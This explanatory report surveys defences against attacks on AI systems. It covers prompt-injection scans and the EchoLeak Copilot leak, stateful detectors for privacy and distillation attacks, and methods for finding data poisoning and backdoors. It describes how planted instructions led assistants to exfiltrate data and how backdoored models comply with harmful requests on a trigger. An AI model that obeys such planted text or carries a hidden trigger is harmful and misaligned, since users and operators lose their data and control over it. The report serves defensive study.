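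The scan therefore wrongly flagged about 10,700 of 1.2 billion pages, a false positive rate of roughly 0.0009%. More than half of the pages it flagged were still harmless, because confirmed injections are rare, at about eight pages per million. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would have flagged about 12 million harmless pages to find the same 9,676 pages with confirmed injections.

The true positive rate is unknown, because nobody read the pages where no phrase matched. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections, including further cases from two search engines for internet-connected machines, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. Injections may be harder to recognise than this result suggests, because a search for known phrases mostly finds attacks that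 use them.

Invisibility was a better clue. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display, and formatting hid many of the others. However, many of the people who planted them were protecting their own material. About 4,100 injections were instructions to AI systems not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system's confidential instructions. An operator who treats every hidden instruction as an attack will spend a lot of time investigating text that publishers added to protect their copyright.

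Google's threat intelligence researchers described a similar scan in April 2026. They first searched for known phrases, which returned mostly harmless text. They then had the Gemini model judge whether each passage seemed out of place in its document, and reviewed the results by hand. They found few attempts to steal data, and those were crude. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the researchers gave no counts, so the rise could be from a very small base.

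Neither scan offers the clinic much reassurance, because both relied mainly on archives of public pages. The clinic's assistant reads private mail, where an attacker can tailor a message to one target.

### Labelling text by origin

The clinic's software can mark the letter as outside material before passing it to the model. The label makes the model somewhat less likely to follow instructions in the letter. David C reports that Microsoft found this effect with several ways of marking data, and that even simple tags around outside text can help.

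Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections found on the web. When the models received a page as plain text, they followed the injection in up to 8% of trials, and smaller models were the most susceptible. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. Most of these injections were crude, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

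Labels also help with detection if ordinary software, rather than the model, tracks them. If the assistant copies an email address from the letter into a message, the address should keep its label. A monitor can then detect that the recipient's address came from an outsider, which is far more suspicious than an unfamiliar address typed by the doctor. Anything the model writes after reading the letter may reflect its contents, so a strict system would label the summary too.

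Under a stricter rule, which David C takes from an online exchange between developers, a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The author of the letter may not see the patient list, so the assistant may not fetch it while working on the letter. The system would refuse the request at 10:02:09 and log the refusal. The rule is simple to enforce and does not depend on recognising the attack, but it also blocks useful work. For example, a doctor might ask the assistant to read the letter and check whether the clinic has treated the patient before, and would then have to approve the lookup.

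### Comparing actions with the task

The simplest way to compare actions with the task is to keep a fixed list of the tools each task needs. Summarising a letter requires only reading it and writing text, so a request for the patient list breaks the rule however the attacker phrased the instruction. David C favours safeguards like this, which do not depend on a language model.

Fixed lists work less well when the doctor says "deal with this letter", which might legitimately require looking up a record and emailing a colleague. For such open-ended tasks, an operator can have a classifier judge each tool call before the system carries it out. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, uses a classifier to block potentially dangerous calls and probes to inspect the results that tools return. Anthropic argues for using both because an attack would have to defeat each independently.

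How much the second check adds depends on whether the two checks miss the same attacks. Suppose each catches 80% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of honest letters, and their errors are independent. If an alarm from either check is enough, the clinic catches 96% of attacks and flags about 2% of honest letters, or 40 a day if 2,000 arrive daily. If it requires both alarms, it catches 64% of attacks and averages one false alarm every five days. If the checks always miss the same attacks, together they catch 80% under either rule. Their false alarms may also coincide. For example, an honest letter asking the clinic to send a list of patients to a vaccination team could set off both.

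### Watching where data goes

At the last check, software can count the patient records in a message and check whether the clinic has written to the recipient before. This doesn't require interpreting the letter, and it also catches leaks with other causes, such as a confused assistant or a dishonest employee. It works well for a list of hundreds of patients but poorly for a single record, because clinics send individual records to other hospitals every day. The software must also hold suspicious messages until someone has reviewed them, because an alarm after sending is too late to prevent a breach.

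When one check raises an alarm, an investigator can use records from the others to help explain it. The investigator can trace the blocked email back to the letter that supplied the address, then search other mail for the same text. The search is worthwhile because, as Anthropic notes, an attacker can send one message to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. David C advises operators to consider logging the model's full inputs and outputs as well as every tool call. Failed calls are especially worth checking, since attackers will probably need several tries and the early ones may cause errors.

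### How often injections still succeed

AI companies publish success rates for injections against their own models. These figures combine the model's resistance with the effect of any safeguards around it, so they do not show how many attacks a detector would flag. Anthropic uses a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and model developers. The benchmark's 37 scenarios are based on attacks from public competitions and test whether an attacker can get an agent to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or deleting files.

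Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. The figure for Fable 5 was 2.8%. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1, from September, as its most robust model yet on this benchmark. The tests of Fable 5.1 included a product feature that can pass a request to an older model when a classifier blocks it.

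In a separate test of agents that operate a web browser, Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers also repeat whatever works instead of choosing attacks at random.

If an attacker writes to 1,000 clinics that use the same assistant with similar settings, the clinics are likely to fail together. The attack may work on nearly all of them or on none, even though an average of 2% would suggest about 20. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

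More resistant models also leave operators with less evidence of attempted attacks. If the clinic's assistant ignores the planted instruction, it makes no strange request for the patient list, so only the scan of the letter can reveal the attempt.

### EchoLeak: a leak without a tool call

The best-documented case in a widely used product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An outsider could send an employee an email containing planted instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal files and include confidential data in its reply in a form that sent it out. The employee did not have to click anything and would have seen, at most, something like a broken image.

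In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the case from public information. Microsoft learned of the flaw in January 2025, when security researchers at Aim Labs reported it with a working demonstration. Nothing in the reconstruction suggests that there was an earlier alert. Microsoft was working on a fix by April and completed it on its servers in May. The flaw became public on June 11.

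Three safeguards failed: a classifier that scanned incoming text for injections, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's replies, and a browser rule that limited which sites the application could contact. Copilot only wrote an answer, so there was no suspicious tool call to compare with the employee's request. The application that displayed the answer then made the outgoing connection automatically. An operator who logged only tool calls would have had no record of the leak, so a reply that can trigger a connection needs the same scrutiny as a tool call.

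Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. This is reassuring only to the extent that its logs would have recorded such an attack, and Reddy and Gujral do not describe those logs. To rule out earlier attacks, an investigator would look for past sessions in which Copilot read an outside email, wrote a reply containing a web address, and caused a connection when the reply appeared. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping records of prompts, sources and outgoing traffic for such investigations.

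They also think that scanning outgoing traffic for personal data and suspicious addresses would not have been enough to stop the leak, but that tighter limits on the sites the application could contact would have stopped it. This is informed reasoning, since they did not reproduce the attack or run any experiments.

### The Binance theft: how much did AI matter?

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance after months inside its systems, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). Binance's incident report describes a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool, according to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026). EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the internal AI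 tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold the currency.

Nobody acted in time on whatever Binance's logs recorded during those months. At least some traces must have survived, because the company could describe the attack route by November 3, five days after the theft. It has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral (2026), *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*.

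Commentators disagree about what part AI played. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames employees who let AI write their code. A cybersecurity expert quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* points instead to Binance's own AI tools, which became part of the attack. Neither explanation accounts for the whole theft, because fake recruiters and tampered software can also work against a company that uses no AI. The internal tool may still have mattered because it led the attackers to the wallet engineers.

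The theft should not count as a confirmed prompt injection, because attackers can misuse an AI tool either by planting text for it to read or by taking over an employee's account and giving the tool orders. Scanning incoming documents could help only against planted text. Comparing the tool's actions with the engineer's work, and watching which machines the tool contacted, could have produced a warning in either case.

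## What do sequences of queries reveal that single queries do not?

Suppose someone with access to a hospital's risk model submits one patient's record 4,000 times in an afternoon, changing the age or blood pressure slightly each time. Each request is a valid record with plausible values, so a detector that judges requests one at a time has no basis for flagging any of them. A detector that compares each request with earlier ones could detect the repetition almost immediately. Researchers call this approach stateful detection.

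### Why attackers need thousands of queries

An attacker who cannot see inside a model learns about it only from its answers, and a single answer reveals little. If the model returns only "high risk" or "low risk", each answer gives at most one bit of information. Finding the point between a high-risk record and a low-risk record where the answer changes takes few queries, because each query can halve the remaining gap, and ten narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. But even a 32-by-32-pixel color photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and many attacks depend on how the answer changes as any of them varies. The attacker therefore has to query the model many times around the same starting image.

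*PrivMon* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives typical query counts for two privacy attacks. Membership inference takes 4,000 to 5,000 queries when the attacker uses adversarial examples to test how stable the model's answer is, since answers tend to be more stable for records the model trained on. Model inversion takes about 55,000 queries. The attacker improves an artificial image step by step to reconstruct a representative piece of training data, such as the face of someone a recognition system can identify.

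Operators can partly control how many queries an attacker needs. If a model returns its confidence, one query per record may be enough for membership inference, which would leave a stateful detector with nothing to compare. Hiding the confidence forces the attacker to send many similar queries, which a detector can look for, but it does not stop the attack. Ko and colleagues cite an attack that used only the model's labels and still identified training images with 89.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, compared with 83% to 88% for attacks that used confidence scores.

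### Early stateful detectors

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) looks for attempts to copy a model by querying it. For each new query, the detector measures the distance to the same customer's most similar earlier query that received the same answer. An honest customer's distances tend to form a bell curve. An attacker's program often generates queries by a fixed rule, such as moving a set distance from the last one, so many of the distances are nearly identical. PRADA uses the Shapiro–Wilk test to measure how closely the distances fit a bell curve, and raises an alarm when the fit is poor. The test needs many distances, so no single query can trigger the alarm by itself.

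Chen, Carlini and Wagner's *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a more direct method for detecting people who are searching for adversarial examples. The detector computes the average distance from a new query to its nearest neighbours among the earlier ones, and flags the query if that average is unusually small. It measures distance between features from a neural network, so it can recognise two versions of a picture even if many pixels differ. Ko and colleagues object that the operator has to train this network on the protected model's training data, which may be too sensitive to share with whoever runs the detector. Comparing each query with the whole history also becomes very slow as the history grows.

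*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) is much faster because it compares short fingerprints. A hash function turns data into a fixed-length code, and identical data always gets the same code. Blacklight rounds an image's pixel values so that tiny changes disappear, cuts the result into overlapping segments, hashes each segment and keeps a small selection of the hashes as the fingerprint. If two images share many hashes, they are almost certainly versions of the same picture. But the fingerprints depend on exact pixel positions, so a photograph rotated by a few degrees may share no hashes with the original, even though it looks the same to a person.

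### PrivMon

PrivMon is the main stateful detector designed for privacy attacks. It examines each query before the model answers, and does not need access to the model or its training data. To score a query x, it calculates

D(x) = (1/K) × Σ ‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖₂

where x₁ to x_K are the K most similar past queries, φ(x) is the list of features that a neural network computes from x, and ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary straight-line distance. If D(x) is below a threshold, PrivMon flags the query. Ko and colleagues set K to 2 and took the features from AlexNet, an image recognition network already trained on public photographs. Distances between its features correspond well to how similar two images look to people, so a rotated photograph stays close to the original.

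Finding the nearest past queries would take too long if PrivMon compared the new query with all of them in detail. It therefore uses locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar inputs similar codes. (An ordinary hash function gives unrelated codes to inputs that differ at all.) PrivMon draws a random plane through the space of features and records a 1 if the query lies on one side and a 0 if it lies on the other. If the angle between two feature lists is θ degrees, a random plane puts them on the same side with probability

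1 − θ/180

Ko and colleagues used 2,048 such planes. Two lists 10 degrees apart would agree on about 94% of the digits, and two lists 80 degrees apart on about 56%. PrivMon uses the codes to find likely neighbours, then compares the new query in detail only with those.

It also keeps only the latest 5,000 queries, in a sliding window. On a service that receives a million queries a day, the window covers about seven minutes.

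Ko and colleagues tested PrivMon against four attacks in which the attacker sees only the model's labels. Two of them, HSJA and QEBA, are boundary-based membership inference attacks, in which the attacker measures how far an image is from the point where the label changes. In the third, the attacker infers membership from how the label changes when the image is shifted or rotated. The fourth, BREPMI, is a model inversion attack on face recognition. PrivMon detected the attacks after the first two queries, using the same threshold for all of them.

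The researchers also measured how well it separated all the attack queries from harmless ones, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack query gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. In a second experiment, PrivMon rejected the queries it flagged, and the researchers measured how often the attacks still succeeded:

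| Attack | AUC, Blacklight | AUC, PrivMon | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PrivMon | Harmless queries flagged by PrivMon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-based membership inference | 98–99% | near 100% | 85–97% | 50–51% | 0–1.8% |
| Transformation-based membership inference | 50–56% | 87–95% | 79–94% | 50–74% | 1.6–4.5% |
| Model inversion | 52–53% | 69–92% | 65–89% | 10–12% | 0–0.1% |

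PrivMon made boundary-based membership inference attacks little better than guessing, which is right 50% of the time. It was less successful against shifted images on CIFAR-100, where the attacker was still right 74% of the time. Blacklight could barely distinguish the transformed images from harmless traffic, which supports comparing features instead of pixels.

A detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms. At a false positive rate of 4.5%, a service that receives a million harmless queries a day would reject 45,000 of them. Ko and colleagues suggest that the system could return a fake or random answer to a flagged query instead of rejecting it. That would be dangerous in a hospital, where a doctor might act on a random risk score, so rejecting the query or alerting staff would be safer.

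PrivMon is fast enough for a modest service. On one server, it processed more than 2.2 million images of 32 by 32 pixels a day, but only about 540,000 of 64 by 64 pixels. Medical scans are far larger, though a detector could shrink them before comparing them.

### Harmless queries that resemble each other

These tests used research collections of photographs, traffic signs and faces, not traffic from a live service. The method assumes that honest queries usually differ from each other, which is reasonable for such collections but may not hold for a live service. A hospital scanner may send 200 consecutive slices of one patient's chest, each almost identical to the one before. A nurse may correct a typing error and resubmit a record, and an app may retry automatically when the connection fails. Exact repeats are easy to exclude, since they tell an attacker nothing new if the model always gives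 the same answer, but near-duplicates are harder to handle.

The difficulty of telling attacks from honest use is clearest with video. Blacklight treats consecutive frames as harmless. Ko and colleagues think a privacy detector should flag them, because they found that an attacker could use video frames to infer membership in the training data with 87% to 91% accuracy. PrivMon detected such frames with an AUC of 83% on one dataset and 93% on another, while Blacklight scored 75% and 70%. But honest customers who submit videos for analysis send the same kind of sequence, so detecting more attacks also means more false alarms for them. The operator has to use other evidence to distinguish the two, such as whether the account belongs to a device that normally sends series of images.

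### One account or all of them?

PRADA and the detector by Chen, Carlini and Wagner keep a separate query history for each customer. This reduces the computation needed for comparisons and prevents false alarms when two unrelated customers submit similar pictures. But an attacker who uses many accounts leaves only a few queries in each history. Blacklight and PrivMon avoid this problem by comparing queries across all customers.

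However, harmless queries match by coincidence more often as the pool grows. Suppose one pair of harmless queries in a million is similar enough to count as a match. A new query then has about a 0.5% chance of matching something in a pool of 5,000, and nearly a 10% chance in a pool of 100,000. Requiring two close neighbours instead of one reduces these coincidences, but they still become more common as the pool grows.

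A small window has its own cost, because an attacker's queries may be too far apart to appear in it together. Ko and colleagues calculated how much protection the window gives. If a service handles Q queries a day and an attacker must send M queries within T days, then some window of size w contains at least

⌈w / ⌈QT/M⌉⌉

malicious queries, where the brackets mean rounding up. With a million queries a day, an attack of 50,000 queries in 30 days and a window of 5,000, the result is 9. Since PrivMon can detect an attack from its first two queries, nine should be plenty. An attack slow enough to leave only one query in each window would take at least 250 days.

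This guarantee covers the attack as a whole, which may consist of smaller attacks on many records. Nine queries about nine people might not resemble each other. When Ko and colleagues tested PrivMon against transformation-based attackers who knew its design, it missed 90% to 98% of the malicious queries with a window of 5,000. A window of 100,000 reduced the misses to between 9% and 30% but raised the false positive rate to between 5% and 10%. On a million harmless queries a day, that would be 50,000 to 100,000 false alarms.

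### Distillation: detecting campaigns in production

The best-documented use of stateful detection in real services is to detect distillation, which means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation targets the model rather than the people in its training data, but detecting it relies on the same kind of evidence about accounts an operator would need to find a distributed privacy attack.

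Distillation is often legitimate. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies routinely distil their own largest models into cheaper ones, as Google does with Gemini Flash, and that academics use distillation in research. AI companies object when competitors do it without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

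These totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. The prompts could look just as ordinary. One example from Anthropic asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, as thousands of honest customers might. The company became suspicious because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

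OpenAI described a campaign with even less activity per account. The operators were trying to obtain the model's protected reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest signs to the first week of July 2026. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that matched the campaign's pattern, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. That is an average of four prompts per user over two days, so no plausible limit on individual usage would have stopped the campaign. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

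An operator can detect such a campaign by adding up weak evidence across users. Suppose one honest user in 100,000 sends a prompt that fits the pattern. A single match would not justify banning anyone. But if a million people use the service over those two days, the operator should expect about ten honest users to match, give or take three, so 4,000 matches could not be a coincidence. This calculation assumes the operator already knows which pattern to count, and finding the pattern may take up most of the investigation.

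### Which signals link accounts?

Anthropic's investigators found identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing in the traffic that they attributed to DeepSeek. American security agencies recommend further signals in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from September. Each signal can also have an innocent explanation:

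| Signal | Reported or recommended by | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many accounts send variations of one prompt | Anthropic | They use the same software, which fills in a standard template |
| Accounts share a payment method | Anthropic | An employer pays for its staff |
| Accounts are active at the same moments | Anthropic | Companies schedule large jobs overnight |
| A new account immediately uses its full allowance | NSA, CISA and FBI | A company moves a finished product from another provider |
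| Usage is very high for the price of the subscription | NSA, CISA and FBI | A programmer runs several agents all day |

A hospital group that uses Claude to summarise letters could show the first three signals at once. But its summaries would probably cover whatever patients needed, while a distillation campaign concentrates on what is most useful for training. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and saw a particularly revealing change: nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

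The agencies also recommend comparing evidence between model developers, cloud platforms and the resellers that give access to several models, because one provider may see only a small part of a campaign. Anthropic found a single reseller network that controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. This mixing makes the campaign harder to find, and banning the whole network also cuts off the unrelated customers.

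These signals would be less useful against a small privacy attack. A membership inference attack of 5,000 queries is about one three-thousandth the size of the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, so it would barely show up in measures of volume, even if it came from a handful of accounts. Shared payment details and coordinated timing might still connect the accounts, but an operator would probably first need a similarity test like PrivMon's to notice the attack.

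### Results and costs

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by about 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying, more specifically, that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is now 10 to 100 times lower.

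Anthropic can count only the extraction it knows about, so the figure is not a detection rate and may leave out campaigns it has not found. Much of the reduction may also come from restricting access rather than recognising attackers. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic changed how customers can reuse Claude's reasoning, added a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and tightened usage limits for accounts that keep trying. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting an attack.

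Even when a model's reasoning is protected, a competitor can still benefit from the rest of its output. In Anthropic's tests, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, and one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that some defences look effective only because researchers stop testing too early, and that defences that consider whole batches of queries could work better.

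Blocking distillers also affects honest customers. 许 reports that the classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%, so a customer who sends a million harmless requests might have up to 1,000 blocked. These errors probably affect people who study how models reason more than people who translate menus, because their prompts more often resemble extraction. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, provided that the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%, so a customer pays even when the classifier blocks their request by mistake. Some developers also had to update their software. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens.

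The American agencies also recommend that operators subtly alter responses when they suspect distillation. As with PrivMon's fake answers, the drawback is that a wrongly suspected customer may never find out that they are receiving slightly worse answers, whereas a blocked customer knows something is wrong and can complain.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes combining model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI bans thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of accounts a week, removing whole networks at once. These figures measure how much enforcement OpenAI does, but not how many campaigns went undetected or how many accounts were banned wrongly.

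### Who was behind the accounts?

An operator can detect a campaign without knowing who runs it. Showing that a group of accounts work together and break the rules is enough to justify blocking them. Identifying the people or company responsible, called attribution, requires different evidence, and outsiders have been able to check very little of it.

Anthropic says it attributed each of the three campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata, and other traces of the infrastructure. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. The timing of the third campaign matched MiniMax's public product plans. These are sensible kinds of evidence, but Anthropic published none of the underlying data.

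OpenAI disclosed less. It linked a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson notes that the company gave no technical evidence for the link. When Johnson's publication, CyberScoop, asked for more, OpenAI declined "for security reasons". The refusal is understandable, because publishing the evidence could help attackers avoid detection, but it means readers cannot verify the link themselves.

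In their advisory, the agencies accuse Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's February report, and say that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They date DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the source models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Either the period or the list must be wrong. This is a reason to treat the advisory's details with caution, though it does not show that the accusation is false.

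DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's February allegations, or to requests for comment, when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. CyberScoop also asked Moonshot about OpenAI's allegation in September, and Johnson's article includes no reply from the company.

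## Can poisoned data and backdoors be found after deployment?

A backdoored model passes ordinary tests because the tests do not contain its trigger. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) built such a model by tampering with 600 training images of handwritten digits, so that a small square in the corner made the model answer "7". On normal digits the model was right 98.86% of the time, slightly more often than a model trained on clean data (98.62%). On digits with the square, it answered "7" 99.86% of the time.

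Trying random inputs is not a practical way to find a backdoor, because a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. An operator therefore has to look for a backdoor's side effects, either in the model itself or in live traffic when someone uses the trigger.

### How little poisoned data is enough?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in language models of every size they tested. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. At every size, 100 documents were too few. For the largest model, which read over 20 times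 as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

The backdoor only made the model write gibberish after the trigger phrase, which is far less harmful than leaking data or sabotaging code. The largest model was also small by current standards, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

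The researchers did plant a more harmful behaviour during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples a hundredfold. The number needed is not always 250, but an operator can still be at risk when only a tiny share of the data comes from strangers.

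Spot checks are very unlikely to find poisoned documents at these rates. If all documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training data would contain about 155 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

### Blending inputs while the system runs

STRIP checks live inputs to an image classifier for triggers. A trigger has to work on any picture the attacker puts it in, so it tends to keep working when the picture changes drastically. When a new image arrives, the software makes copies of it, blends each with a different image from a small clean set kept by the operator, and runs the model on all of them. If the original picture is normal, blending makes the model's answers uncertain. If it contains a trigger, the model keeps giving the attacker's chosen answer with high confidence.

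STRIP measures the uncertainty as entropy, in bits. For blend n, the model gives each class i a probability yᵢ, and the entropy is

Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

The score of the input is the average over the N blends:

H = (1/N) × Σ Hₙ

Suppose a model chooses between three traffic signs and the software makes two blends of each photograph. For a clean photograph, the model gives probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% on one blend, an entropy of 1.5 bits, and 90%, 10% and 0% on the other, an entropy of 0.47 bits. The average is 0.98 bits. For a photograph with a trigger, the model gives 99%, 1% and 0% on both blends, and the average is 0.08 bits.

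The formula measures the model's uncertainty about each blend, not how many different classes it predicts across the blends. If the model predicted a different class for every blend with high confidence, the score would also be close to zero, so the test only works if blending makes the model's predictions uncertain.

An operator can set the threshold without having seen an attack. On CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the values follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27, would flag 1% of clean images. Gao and colleagues used 0.28. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered images in each test on photographs and traffic signs, but missed 1.85% of the digits with the square. With ten blends, the check added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that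 took under 5 milliseconds.

Most alarms would still be false at that rate because attacks are rare, but an investigator can look for an object or pattern that many flagged images share. STRIP also assumes that the trigger works on every kind of image, and Gao and colleagues say the method does not cover triggers that work only on certain classes.

Later tests by other researchers were less flattering. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compared defences by a rating that combines the fall in the attack's success with any fall in accuracy:

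rating = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one against an attack that always works scores 1. STRIP averaged 0.83, the best of seven older defences, but on CIFAR-10 it scored only 0.50 against one of the seven attacks. Keenan and colleagues gave each detector the threshold that produced its best score. An operator without known attacks could not choose thresholds this way, so results in practice would probably be worse.

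Keenan and colleagues' own method averaged 0.93. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the model's error on each input changes. Errors on normal inputs tend to move together because those inputs depend on the same parts of the model, while the error on a triggered input moves more independently. The method needs a set of inputs that the operator trusts and considerably more computation than STRIP's extra predictions. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs less computation, then using theirs to confirm its alarms.

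### Watching a language model's output

An operator cannot blend two paragraphs the way they can blend two photographs, so Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words instead. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler signal, the model's confidence in each token it produces. The backdoored models in the paper had seen the attacker's text thousands of times in training, so they reproduced it with near certainty. They were less certain in ordinary writing, where several words would often fit. ConfGuard raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%. It needs only the probability of each chosen token, which many commercial services provide, and adds almost no delay.

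Wang and colleagues report that the method detected nearly 100% of attacks with few false alarms in most of their tests, which covered three models and five attacks. But they limited replies to 50 tokens, and longer replies are more likely to contain a harmless run of near-certain words, such as a quoted legal notice, that could trigger a false alarm. The method also assumes that the attacker wants one fixed text, so it would have little to detect if the backdoor subtly changed the model's advice.

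Triggers based on meaning are also harder for some detectors to catch. Keenan and colleagues trained a model to misbehave whenever a user's biography indicated that the user was a software engineer. The AUC of a detector based on Mahalanobis distance was 0.55, close to random guessing, while their own detector's was 0.98.

### Scanning a finished model

An operator who downloads a model can search it for backdoors before any attacker uses one. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft built for this. It works without any knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour:

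1. The scanner prompts the model in ways that tend to make it recite training data. Backdoored models often recite the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It searches 510 such outputs for strings that keep recurring.
3. It adds pieces of these strings to ordinary questions and scores the effect. With a real trigger, the model pays unusually little attention from the question to the trigger, its output becomes less random, and its answer differs from the usual one.
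4. It tries the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence), which matters to anyone scanning thousands of models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two competing methods and found lower detection rates for them than the original papers reported.

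Part of a trigger phrase can be enough to activate a language model's backdoor, so the scanner does not have to recover the whole phrase. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The scanner needs the model's files, and Microsoft (2026), in its announcement of the research, says that it does not work on models available only through an online interface. Microsoft recommends it as one component of a wider defence.

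Microsoft's scanner was designed mainly for triggers that are fixed strings, and its first step, sampling text from the model, may fail for other kinds. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the trigger. That experiment tested a simple form of sampling, not Microsoft's complete scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by meaning when they already knew the harmful behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

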